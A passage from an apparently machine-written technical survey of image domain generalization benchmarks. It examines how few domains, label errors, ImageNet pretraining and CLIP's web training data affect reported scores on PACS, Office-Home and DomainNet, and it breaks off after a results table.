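Finally, the gain should survive changes to the set-up that are unrelated to the method. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels. SagNet then scored 82.5 ± 1.1 and ERM 84.1 ± 0.3, which reverses the order. The reversal is also weak evidence, since the 1.6-point gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The PACS results therefore don't show which of the two is better. With the usual pretraining, SagNet leads by 1.6 points on Office-Home and trails by 0.6 on DomainNet.

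### Four tests that share their training data

PACS has only four styles, and researchers want to conclude from it that a method will help on a style nobody has tried. For that purpose the sample size is four, however many pictures each style has, even if the gain on those four styles is measured perfectly.

With a ResNet-18, MixStyle beat plain training in all four domains, by margins ranging from 0.1 points on photos to 7.1 on paintings, with an average of 4.2. The four gains have a standard deviation of 3.3, so their average has a standard error of 3.3/√4, about 1.7. With only four values, the 95% confidence interval extends 3.2 standard errors either way, from roughly −1 to +9.5. The interval includes zero, so even this large average gain leaves open whether MixStyle would help on average across new styles.

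More pictures would hardly change this. If τ is the spread of the true gain between domains, *m* the number of domains, *n* the number of pictures in each and *s* the spread due to individual pictures, then

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{s^2}{mn}$$

Only the last term shrinks as *n* grows. For MixStyle on PACS, the test pictures alone would give a standard error of about half a point. Unlimited pictures in the same four styles would cut the total standard error from 1.7 points to about 1.6, while eight styles, each with as many pictures as now, would cut it to about 1.2.

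Counting the domains each method wins is a cruder test with the same limit. If two methods are equally good and luck decides each domain, a method named in advance will win all four domains of PACS or Office-Home one time in 16, or about 6%. Winning all four therefore falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. On DomainNet, which has six domains, the chance of winning every domain by luck is one in 64.

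Even that is generous, because it assumes the tests are independent. On PACS, the network tested on sketches and the one tested on cartoons share two of their three training domains, photos and paintings. Photos are in the training set for three of the four tests, so a method that happens to suit the PACS photos will benefit in all three. On DomainNet, any two tests share four of their five training domains.

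Li and colleagues chose the four styles to be far apart from one another rather than at random, so a method that copes with all four may have passed a harder test than four random styles would provide. Even so, predicting how it will do on a fifth style depends on judging how similar that style is to the others, and the average score contributes little to that judgement.

Adding domains is difficult because every domain must contain the same classes, which Yu and colleagues say makes such datasets much harder to build than ordinary ones. They suggest image generators as a cheaper source, citing Spawrious, a dataset made entirely with one. Software can also create domains by corrupting existing photos. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* counts ImageNet-C as 75 domains because it applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather, at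 five levels of severity each. But five levels of the same blur are hardly independent, so the effective number of domains is nearer 15.

### Wrong labels, and labels that are only half right

The best evidence on label errors in this family of datasets concerns the older photo dataset Office, also called Office-31. In *Adaptiope* (2021), Ringwald and Stiefelhagen went through the 2,817 pictures in Office's Amazon domain and replaced 834 of them, nearly 30%. Some labels were wrong, such as a laptop labelled as a backpack and an icon for an extended warranty labelled as a computer. Other pictures showed a monitor, a keyboard and a computer together but carried only one of the three labels. They also found 71 exact duplicates, and the "bike helmet" class included motorcycle helmets in this domain but not in the other two.

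Four domain adaptation methods scored 4.3 to 5.3 points higher on the new version than on the old, averaged over the six pairs of domains. Nearly all of the gain came from the pairs in which Amazon was the test domain. One method, SymNet, gained 17.2 points when going from webcam pictures to the cleaned Amazon pictures. Cleaning made little difference when Amazon was the training domain, and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. Networks can tolerate some bad labels in training, but when a test label is wrong, a correct answer counts as a mistake.

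The 30% figure covers more than errors, because Ringwald and Stiefelhagen also replaced duplicates, cluttered pictures and product photos taken in ordinary rooms. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the new pictures being clearer. Cleaning changed the ranking only a little. SymNet went from 0.3 points behind the RSDA-DANN method to 0.3 points ahead of it, and the gap between the top two methods shrank from 0.5 to 0.1 points.

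That is about what one would expect if most errors were random. Suppose a share *e* of the test labels is wrong, the wrong labels fall evenly on the other classes, and so do the classifier's mistakes. With K classes, a true gain Δ then appears as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{measured}} = \Delta\left(1 - \frac{eK}{K-1}\right)$$

If 5% of the labels in a seven-class dataset were wrong at random, a true gain of 0.8 points would appear as 0.75. Random errors shrink a gain slightly but don't reverse it. Systematic errors are worse, because a classifier that confuses computers with monitors in the same way as the labels is marked correct.

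Ringwald and Stiefelhagen say that similar problems occur in Office-Home but give no counts. *Towards Accurate and Robust Domain Adaptation under Noisy Environments* (2020) had treated Office-Home as clean and added artificial errors to it. For PACS, Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, point out that people might confuse its sketches of dogs and horses. They deliberately flipped a quarter of the training labels to see how methods cope. None of these three works counts the labels that were originally wrong in PACS or Office-Home.

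Label errors could matter most for the PACS photos. Recent methods exceed 99% accuracy on them, so they misclassify fewer than 17 of the 1,670 photos, and a lead of 0.2 points is about three photos. If even ten of the misclassified photos have a wrong or doubtful label, most of the counted errors are problems with the labels.

DomainNet's doodles were not filtered as its web pictures were, and some of its classes overlap. It has separate classes for "cup", "mug" and "coffee cup", and for "face", "beard", "goatee" and "moustache", so a portrait of a bearded man could fit several classes, but only one counts as correct. Some of the counts also look odd. "Table" is listed as furniture and has 736 infographics, nearly five times the average, and a search for table infographics will readily return tables of numbers. "Nail" is listed as a tool and has 838 paintings, perhaps because "nail painting"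 also means a kind of manicure. The annotators may have rejected all such pictures, but confirming this would require looking at the images.

Infographics and doodles also have the lowest scores. When Yu and colleagues trained on three other domains, accuracy was about 19% on infographics and 11% on doodles, and 47% to 61% on the remaining four. An infographic often mixes several objects with text, and a doodle may be a few hurried strokes, so low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the labels are wrong. But these two domains make up a third of the DomainNet average, and every method mostly fails on them.

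Later researchers often leave these two domains out. *A simple baseline for domain adaptation using rotation prediction* (2019) describes a "standard" version of DomainNet with only real, clipart, sketch and painting images and 126 of the 345 classes. It calls the full set of classes in those four domains "un-curated" and uses it only as a pool of unlabelled pictures, which suggests that the smaller version was selected for quality. The drawback is that the smaller version has only four domains, like PACS and Office-Home.

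*Adaptiope* offers its own remedy, a dataset with exactly 100 checked pictures for each of 123 classes in every domain. No class is too small to affect the results, but the dataset has a similar drawback because it covers only three domains.

### What the small datasets rule out

Training from random weights would be the cleanest way to measure what a method learns from the training domains, but PACS is too small for that. With sketches held out, DomainBed trains on about 4,850 pictures, while a ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights. Office-Home has about 50% more pictures than PACS but nine times as many classes. The paper that introduced it started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, citing the shortage of images.

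Of the datasets they compared, Yu and colleagues consider only DomainNet and NICO++ large enough to train a ResNet or a vision transformer from scratch. NICO++ has 88,866 photos. DomainNet has 414,075 pictures even with its doodles held out, about a third as many as ImageNet. On PACS and Office-Home, every score reflects both what the network learned from the training styles and what it had already learned about photographs.

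## How much of the score comes from ImageNet pretraining?

ImageNet consists of labelled photographs, and many of its labels name things that also appear in PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet. *NICO++* (2022), the paper that introduced the photo dataset of that name, treats ImageNet as effectively an extension of the photo domain in PACS and the "real" domain in DomainNet. A score on such a domain depends on both pretraining and training on the other styles, but researchers usually credit the whole score to the domain generalization method.

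Starting from random weights removes the overlap, but accuracy falls sharply. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), a ResNet-50 trained from random weights got 36.3% on PACS, 17.2% on Office-Home and 7.6% on DomainNet. ERM with ImageNet weights gets 85.5%, 66.5% and 40.9%. The 7.6% on DomainNet probably understates what a network can learn from scratch. Yu and colleagues got 33.3% there after 60,000 training steps, twelve times DomainBed's usual number, even though they had less training data because they held out two domains at a time. PACS and Office-Home have far fewer pictures, so longer training would probably help less on them.

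### Shared classes

*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) counts a class as overlapping with ImageNet if its name matches or nearly matches that of an ImageNet class, or if it is a broader category that contains ImageNet classes. By that rule, most of PACS overlaps with the usual 1,000-class ImageNet.

| PACS class | Nearest ImageNet classes |
|---|---|
| Dog | 120 breeds |
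| Elephant | African elephant, Indian elephant, tusker |
| Guitar | Acoustic guitar, electric guitar |
| Horse | Sorrel (a reddish-brown horse) |
| House | No general class; mobile home is close |
| Person | No general class; scuba diver, groom and baseball player |
| Giraffe | None |

ImageNet has about 150,000 photos of dogs, assuming its dog breeds have an average number of photos each. That is 15 times the number of pictures in all of PACS. Photos of one class can also help a network recognize a similar-looking class. *One Network Doesn't Rule Them All* (2022) notes that zebras can improve a network's features for horses because the two have similar shapes.

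*One-Shot Adaptation of Supervised Deep Convolutional Models* (2013) found that 16 of the 31 classes in the older Office dataset were also in ImageNet. For DomainNet, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) matched 164 of the 345 classes to 463 ImageNet classes, since one DomainNet class can cover many ImageNet ones ("bird" covers 39). For Office-Home, *Adapting Self-Supervised Vision Transformers by Probing Attention-Conditioned Masking Consistency* (2022) found a match for 61 of the 65 classes, but in the full ImageNet, which has nearly 22,000 categories. A near-complete match is not very surprising with that many categories, and the count for the 1,000-class version can only be the same or lower.

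Two datasets can share class names without containing similar pictures. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* gives the example of CIFAR-100, where 61 of the 100 classes are broader versions of ImageNet classes. An ImageNet classifier still does badly on them because the images have such low resolution. A change of style could have the same effect.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* reports how often an ImageNet ResNet-50 with no training on DomainNet misclassifies DomainNet pictures from the 164 classes the two datasets share. The table gives the corresponding accuracies beside those of two networks that Yu and colleagues trained on all 345 classes of the other five domains, one by linear probing (training only the last layer) and the other by fine-tuning.

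| DomainNet domain | No DomainNet training (164 classes) | Linear probing (345 classes) | Fine-tuning (345 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 59.9 | 61.9 | 59.0 |
| Painting | 34.9 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| Clipart | 24.0 | 42.1 | 62.0 |
| Sketch | 18.0 | 31.9 | 50.5 |
| Infograph | 10.4 | 14.5 | 19.0 |
| Quickdraw | 0.8 | 3.4 | 12.6 |

The first column covers an easier set of classes, so small differences between columns mean little. On real photos, the ImageNet classifier was about as accurate as the networks trained on hundreds of thousands of DomainNet pictures. On clipart and sketches, training on the other styles more than doubled accuracy. The ImageNet classifier often labelled clipart and paintings "comic book", infographics "website" and sketches "envelope", so it was recognizing the style instead of the object.

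### Linear probing against fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues compared linear probing with fine-tuning to find out how much of a score comes from ImageNet pretraining. Linear probing trains only the last layer, so the training styles can affect only how the pretrained features are mapped to classes. If fine-tuning scores no higher, the network learned little from those styles that it hadn't already learned from ImageNet.

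They ran both on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using DomainBed's procedure. The table also gives each domain's distance from ImageNet, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Held-out domain | Distance from ImageNet (FID) | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Probing minus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home: Real-World | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 | +4.0 |
| Office-Home: Art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 | +2.9 |
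| Office-Home: Product | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 | +3.8 |
| Office-Home: Clipart | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 | −0.8 |
| PACS: Photo | 104 | 97.7 | 97.4 | +0.3 |
| PACS: Art painting | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 | −14.3 |
| PACS: Cartoon | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 | −26.6 |
| PACS: Sketch | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 | −31.2 |

Probing wins on average on Office-Home (67.9% against 65.5%) and loses heavily on PACS (67.3% against 85.3%). The distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers developed to judge computer-generated images. To compute it, they pass two sets of images through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and record its features for each image. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets and Σ₁ and Σ₂ their covariance matrices, then

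$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

where Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If fur texture has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in ImageNet, and 0.5 and 0.5 in a set of sketches, the distance is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5.

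The advantage of probing shrinks as the distance from ImageNet grows. Yu and colleagues measured the advantage relative to fine-tuning's accuracy, and across the eight domains its rank correlation with FID is −0.95, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order. This is good evidence, but FID measures more than style. By FID, the PACS photos are farther from ImageNet than Office-Home's clipart, probably because they show only seven kinds of thing while ImageNet shows a thousand. FID also tends to be too high for small sets of images, such as the PACS photos.

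Photo datasets gave mixed results. In VLCS, probing beat fine-tuning by 3.7 points on the photos from PASCAL VOC, one of its four collections, but fine-tuning did better on average (77.1% against 76.0%). On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photos, Yu and colleagues report 48.1% for fine-tuning and 37.6% for probing. A dark, blurred picture of a coyote from an automatic camera has little in common with the photos people put on the web, so knowing that a dataset contains photos isn't enough to predict which approach will do better.

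Yu and colleagues also tried versions between probing and fine-tuning, dividing ResNet-50 into four blocks and freezing the first one, two or three. Accuracy rose with the number of frozen blocks on all four domains they plotted: PASCAL VOC, Office-Home's Art and Real-World, and DomainNet's real photos. But probing beats fine-tuning on all four, so this trend was already likely.

Some researchers conclude that in many settings the score comes mostly from the pretrained weights, and they call this a leak of information about the test data.

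### Pretraining without labels

To reduce the leak, Yu and colleagues recommend self-supervised weights, which a network learns from ImageNet's photos without class labels such as "Labrador". They chose the MoCo family of methods, which makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it. The network is trained to give the two copies similar features and other images different ones.

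The table gives the averages for Office-Home. MoCo-v2 is a version for ResNets, and MoCo-v3 is a version for vision transformers.

| Network | Pretraining on ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | With labels | 62.3 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| Vision transformer | With labels | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| Vision transformer | MoCo-v3 | 61.0 | 68.0 |

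Probing loses its advantage when pretraining doesn't use the ImageNet labels, whichever network is used. Changing only the network doesn't remove this advantage. ERM's accuracy on Office-Home falls from 66.5% on the usual leaderboard to 57.3%.

On PACS the labels matter much less. Fine-tuning from MoCo-v2 weights, which are trained without labels, averaged 84.1%, compared with 85.3% from weights trained with labels. Accuracy was lower by 2.0 points on photos, 1.3 on paintings, 0.9 on cartoons and 0.4 on sketches. These differences are small compared with the reported margins, but they shrink as the domains get further from ImageNet. Together with the 36.3% from random weights, these results suggest that PACS scores depend heavily on pretraining but very little on ImageNet's class labels, even though most PACS classes have a counterpart in ImageNet.

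DomainNet is large enough to show which domains gain from pretraining on ImageNet's photos without their labels. Yu and colleagues trained ERM on it from random weights and from MoCo-v2 weights, holding out the same pairs of domains each time. The MoCo-v2 weights added 11.9 points on real photos, 9.3 on paintings, 5.8 on sketches, 5.0 on infographics and 4.2 on clipart. They made almost no difference on quickdraw doodles (12.7% against 12.8%).

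### Does the choice of weights change the winner?

Yu and colleagues ranked ten methods by their average accuracy on PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet, VLCS and NICO++, once for each set of pretrained weights. During training, RSC (representation self-challenging) suppresses the features the network relies on most, which forces it to use others. Fishr makes the variance of training gradients similar across domains. The table gives each method's average, with its rank in brackets. The last column covers only DomainNet and NICO++, the two datasets on which Yu and colleagues also trained from random weights.

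| Method | ResNet-50, labelled ImageNet | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | Vision transformer, MoCo-v3 | ResNet-50, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) | 46.4 (2) |
| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) | 40.1 (9) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) | 41.4 (4) |
| SagNet | 70.2 (4) | 65.2 (9) | 71.2 (9) | 40.7 (8) |
| Mixup | 69.6 (5) | 66.3 (4) | 71.9 (4) | 46.7 (1) |
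| ERM | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) | 41.2 (5) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) | 42.3 (3) |
| GroupDRO | 67.6 (8) | 64.9 (10) | 71.3 (8) | 39.6 (10) |
| IRM | 67.5 (9) | 65.5 (7) | 71.6 (7) | 41.0 (6) |
| MMD | 65.8 (10) | 65.9 (5) | 67.0 (10) | 40.8 (7) |

With MoCo-v2 weights, Fishr drops from third place to eighth, below ERM, and RSC climbs from seventh to second. To judge which weights give the more trustworthy order, Yu and colleagues compared each ranking with the one from random weights, using Spearman's rank correlation:

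$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of methods and dᵢ is the difference between method i's two ranks. For weights pretrained with labels, the squared differences add up to 122, so ρ is 1 − 732/990, or 0.26. For MoCo-v2, ρ is 0.58, and for MoCo-v3 it is 0.60. They conclude that self-supervised weights are a better stand-in for training from scratch than weights pretrained with labels.

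The difference is in the claimed direction, but ten methods are too few to establish it. With ten pairs, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the three does. CORAL ranks second with weights pretrained on labelled images and ninth with random weights, which accounts for 49 of the 122 in the sum of squared rank differences.

Scores in the middle of the table are also very close. With MoCo-v3 weights, the methods from second to ninth lie within 0.8 points, and RSC, in second place, leads ERM by 0.2. With MoCo-v2 weights, Yu and colleagues' summary lists SagNet at 59.2% on Office-Home, but their detailed results for the dataset's four domains average 61.2%. The higher figure would move SagNet from ninth to seventh and Fishr down to ninth.

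The results differ in more than the pretrained weights. Most of the results from pretraining with labels come from DomainBed's own leaderboard. For their new results, Yu and colleagues tried fewer hyperparameter settings, trained longer on DomainNet and held out two of its domains at a time. MMD rose from tenth place to fifth, probably more because its penalty had a lower range than because the pretraining used no labels.

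SWAD is the most stable of the ten methods. Yu and colleagues say that it ranks first on every leaderboard, including those for models trained from random weights. This is true on DomainNet, but on NICO++ Mixup scored 58.8% from random weights and SWAD scored 55.3%.

### Does a win for linear probing mean a leak?

Yu and colleagues take probing's advantage as a sign of leaked test data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, had already given another reason why fine-tuning can lose. They studied a simple network f(x) = vᵀBx, in which the matrix B turns an image x into features and v is the last layer. If X holds the training images and Y the right answers, the gradient that changes B in fine-tuning is

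$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^{\top}v - Y)^{\top}X$$

Every row of this gradient is a combination of training images, so fine-tuning changes B's output only for patterns that occur in those images. The last layer then adjusts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

As a small example of the effect, suppose the right answer for an image is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the strength of its outline and x₂ the strength of its fur texture. The training images are cartoons with outlines but no fur, so x₂ is always 0. The pretrained feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so it already equals the right answer. The last layer multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0.

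- Linear probing changes only v, which rises to 1. The answer is then x₁ + x₂, which is right for cartoons and photos alike.
- Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1, which happens at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. No cartoon has fur, so b₂ stays at 1. The answer is then x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is right for cartoons and too low for any photo with fur.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear networks. As the pretrained features B₀ approach the ideal ones B⋆, and given some mild conditions,

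$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{ood}}(\text{linear probing})}{L_{\mathrm{ood}}(\text{fine-tuning})} \to 0$$

where L_ood is the error on data from a different distribution. The harm comes from a last layer that starts out wrong. They therefore suggest probing first and fine-tuning afterwards, so that the last layer is already nearly right when the features begin to move.

"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" tests this idea on real networks with ten distribution shifts. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than probing on new data like the training data (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower accuracy on shifted data (59.3% against 66.2%). Probing followed by fine-tuning beat both, with 85.7% and 68.9%. The DomainNet test used a smaller version of the dataset, with sketches for training and real photos, clipart and paintings for testing. Fine-tuning got 55.5%,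 probing 79.7% and the combination 80.7%. Probing stayed ahead on average even when the shifted test data were used to choose fine-tuning's learning rate and stopping point, so overfitting does not explain the gap.

These networks started from weights such as MoCo-v2 and CLIP, which were trained without ImageNet's labels, so probing can beat fine-tuning even when no labels have leaked. Fine-tuning won when the shift was very small, and could also win when the features were worse, as with the first version of MoCo.

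That last finding suggests a second explanation for the Office-Home result. When Yu and colleagues replaced the labelled weights with MoCo-v2 weights, probing fell by 24.5 points and fine-tuning by 8.2. Probing may have lost its advantage because the new features were worse for sorting household objects, whether or not there was a leak before. MoCo-v2 was also trained on the same ImageNet photos, only without the labels. If the resemblance between those photos and the test photos is a leak, removing the labels removes only part of it.

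Kumar and colleagues' theory is compatible with Yu and colleagues' account, and Yu and colleagues cite it themselves. The theory assumes that the pretrained features are good for the shifted data, which Kumar and colleagues suggest can happen when the pretraining data covered both the training and the test distribution. They explain how fine-tuning spoils good features, but not where those features came from. For photos of household objects, the obvious source is ImageNet's photos of household objects.

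### Whether it matters

"Leak" is a debatable word for something every developer is free to use. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a pretrained model brings its whole pretraining dataset into development, which makes it hard to claim that any test is truly new to it. But they add that this may not matter, giving the example of a face-recognition system trained on billions of people, which rarely has to handle an unfamiliar face and whose users are happy as long as it works.

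*A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2022) gives results for networks trained only on the Real-World photos in Office-Home and tested on the other three domains. A ResNet-50 with the usual ImageNet weights got 53.9% on Art, 41.2% on Clipart and 59.9% on Product, an average of 51.7%. ConvNeXt-XL, a much larger network pretrained on the full ImageNet, averaged 83.5%. The best adaptation method listed for a ResNet-50 with one labelled domain reached 72.8%, and it also learned from unlabelled images of the target domain. Some of ConvNeXt-XL's lead comes from its size, but the choice of network and weights mattered more than the choice of method.

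Yu and colleagues accept that anyone who only wants high accuracy should use the strongest pretrained weights available. Their protocol has the narrower purpose of measuring how much a method carries over from its training domains to the test domain. The two purposes conflict only on domains where most of the accuracy already comes from pretraining.

A probe, which trains only a classifier on frozen ImageNet features, beat fine-tuning on Office-Home's Art, Product and Real-World images and on DomainNet's real photos. Freezing the network raised the Office-Home average by 2.4 points, about as much as CORAL gained over ERM in DomainBed's leaderboard. A method that scores a point or two above ERM there may only be better at preserving the features the network learned from ImageNet. This may explain part of the success of SWAD and MIRO, and MIRO was designed to do this. On the PACS photos, probing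 and fine-tuning both scored above 97%, so the comparison can't show which is better.

Scores on sketches, cartoons and clipart are better evidence than scores on photos that a method has learned something from its training styles, though the network still needed ImageNet pretraining as a starting point. Fine-tuning on photos, paintings and cartoons raised accuracy on the PACS sketches from 45.9% to 77.1%, a gain that the ImageNet features alone could not supply.

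## What is left to test once models are pretrained on the web?

ImageNet contains very few drawings, so the sketches in PACS are fairly new to a network pretrained on it. They are much less new to CLIP, the usual starting point for recent methods, because it was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, including sketches, cartoons, paintings and clipart. Holding out the PACS sketches keeps them out of fine-tuning, but CLIP has already learned from millions of other drawings.

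### How CLIP learns styles from captions

At each training step, CLIP's image and text networks process a large batch of web images and their captions. Training makes each image's features more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch. If z_j stands for the features of image j, w_j for those of its caption, and N for the number of pairs, the image half of the loss is

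$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}\to\mathrm{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j,w_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j,w_m\rangle/\tau)}$$

The other half swaps images and captions. The fraction is the zero-shot classification formula with captions in place of class names, which is why CLIP can classify pictures without further training.

Suppose a batch contains a photo of a dog, a clipart horse and a pencil drawing of a guitar. The drawing has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with each of the other two. With a temperature of τ = 0.1, the right caption gets a probability of 0.58, and the drawing's loss is 0.55. Training lowers the loss by moving the drawing closer to its caption, which contains the word "guitar". It also moves photos of guitars closer to captions with that word.

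Pretraining data scraped from the web, such as the roughly 400 million image-caption pairs in the public LAION-400M collection, is not sorted by style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, estimates the share of "renditions" in LAION-200M, a version of that collection without near-duplicates. Renditions are sketches, paintings, clipart and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. They made up 7.9% of the images by a strict count and 13.9% by a looser one, compared with 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet's training set. Even by the strict count, LAION-200M contains nearly 16 million renditions, about 1,600 times the number of images in PACS.

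### Copies of the test images, and other images in the same style

Sample contamination means the pretraining data contain the test images or near copies of them. Domain contamination means the data contain other images in the same style. If LAION includes one of the PACS giraffe drawings, the PACS test has sample contamination. If LAION includes a million other line drawings but none from PACS, the test has only domain contamination.

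In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues searched LAION for the images closest to the standard datasets' test images and found some exact duplicates.

Copies of test images are easier to remove from training data than images that only share their style. In an earlier study, Mayilvahanan and others deleted the LAION-200M images that closely resembled those in six ImageNet test sets, one of which consists of sketches. CLIP still did well on the test sets after training on the rest, which suggested that it could generalize. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images, or about 12 million, were renditions. The earlier study had therefore removed most of the copies but left most of the renditions.

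### Training CLIP without drawings

To remove a whole style, Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed a way to recognize it automatically. They had one person label 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, at 750 to 1,000 images an hour. Natural images were photos and realistic computer graphics with fine texture. Ambiguous ones included collages and pictures that consisted mostly of text. Two other people relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original on 93%.

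They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set a threshold strict enough that 98% of the images accepted into each class, natural or rendition, belonged there. As a result, the classifiers accepted only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in a validation set. Running the classifiers on LAION-200M produced two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million.

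The style tests needed cleaning too, because some DomainNet images are labeled with the wrong domain. By a hand count, about a tenth of the paintings were natural images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the strict classifiers to make clean versions of the DomainNet and ImageNet test sets.

They trained CLIP from scratch on several datasets of about 57 million images each and tested it zero-shot. The table gives average accuracy on the clean test sets. The photo tests are DomainNet's "real" images and four photo sets with ImageNet classes. The style tests are DomainNet's other five domains, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

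| Training images | Share of renditions | Photo tests | Style tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | almost none | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | about 23% | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | about 28% | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | estimated 8% to 14% | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half its accuracy on the cleaned style tests and none on the photo tests. On the original, uncleaned style tests it lost slightly less than half, scoring 22.0% against 40.7% for CLIP trained on the random sample, because some of the "paintings" and "infographics" in those tests are photos.

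The drop in accuracy hardly depended on the amount of training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 45 million images, and on most of the clean style tests the model trained on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as the model trained on a random sample. They expect the same at larger scales, which is plausible, but the CLIP models that other researchers fine-tune were typically trained on at least 400 million images, many times more than the largest set in this experiment.

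Some of the loss may come from missing objects rather than style, because removing renditions also changes the mix of objects, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control. DomainNet has a class for dragons, for instance, and hardly any photos of dragons exist. The measured loss may also be too small, because the natural-image classifier was 95% precise on a separate test set, so a few of the images in LAION-Natural may be renditions.

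CLIP trained on natural images still scored 17.8% on tests with hundreds of classes, far better than guessing. Some of what it learned from photos therefore transfers to drawings, but no more than for networks trained on ImageNet, according to Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They didn't fine-tune their models on other styles, however, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a model would classify the PACS sketches after learning from the paintings and cartoons.

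### What a few drawings add

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the proportions of photos and renditions while keeping the total fixed. They give the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1 in the text, but as between 1:1 and 3:1 in the figure caption. Both ranges contain a far larger share of renditions than the web does, but the discrepancy leaves it unclear which kind of image should be in the majority. "Best" means best on both kinds of test together, so someone who cares only about photos would choose a different ratio.

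In another experiment, they added increasing numbers of renditions to a fixed set of natural images. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on the style tests. Models appear to learn features from photos that also apply to drawings, so they need only a modest number of drawings to connect the two.

The table above is consistent with this. The random sample has at most about half as many renditions as the 23% mixture, yet it scored only 1.2 points lower on the style tests. Some of its ambiguous images, which mix photographic and drawn elements, may have helped.

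### Sorting the test images by how well CLIP already matches them

Teterwak and colleagues asked how much of a fine-tuned model's score was already there before fine-tuning. For each test image I, they took the text T that names its correct class, such as "a photo of a giraffe", and measured how well the pretrained model matched the two:

$$\mathrm{AlignmentScore}(I,T) = \frac{\langle f_I(I), f_T(T)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

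Here f_I and f_T are CLIP's image and text networks. This score was a good predictor of accuracy after fine-tuning on the other domains. Accuracy was close to zero for some of the worst-matched images and close to perfect for the best-matched ones.

Resemblance to the pretraining images was a much weaker predictor of accuracy. When the test images were split by similarity to their nearest LAION image, accuracy on PACS was 97.2% for the more similar part and 95.6% for the less similar part. On DomainNet, the figures were 61.4% and 55.3%. A similar LAION image is of little help if its caption doesn't name the object.

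They then split each dataset at an alignment score of 0.21, where accuracy began to climb, and called the images above that score "in-pretraining" and those below it "out-of-pretraining". They left out images scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and the few above 0.40, which often had the class name written in the picture.

All the fine-tuned models in the table started from the same web-pretrained OpenCLIP vision transformer and were trained on the full datasets. Each cell gives accuracy on the in-pretraining part, the out-of-pretraining part and the whole dataset.

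| Method | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no fine-tuning | 98.5 / 81.4 / 97.0 | 88.9 / 48.1 / 85.4 | 74.9 / 26.3 / 59.5 |
| ERM | 87.1 / 76.9 / 85.2 | 78.1 / 42.9 / 75.0 | 63.1 / 22.3 / 50.5 |
| CORAL | 84.3 / 74.1 / 83.2 | 76.1 / 42.6 / 73.2 | 63.3 / 22.3 / 50.6 |
| SAGM | 90.1 / 74.2 / 87.5 | 79.5 / 44.5 / 76.4 | 64.3 / 23.0 / 51.5 |
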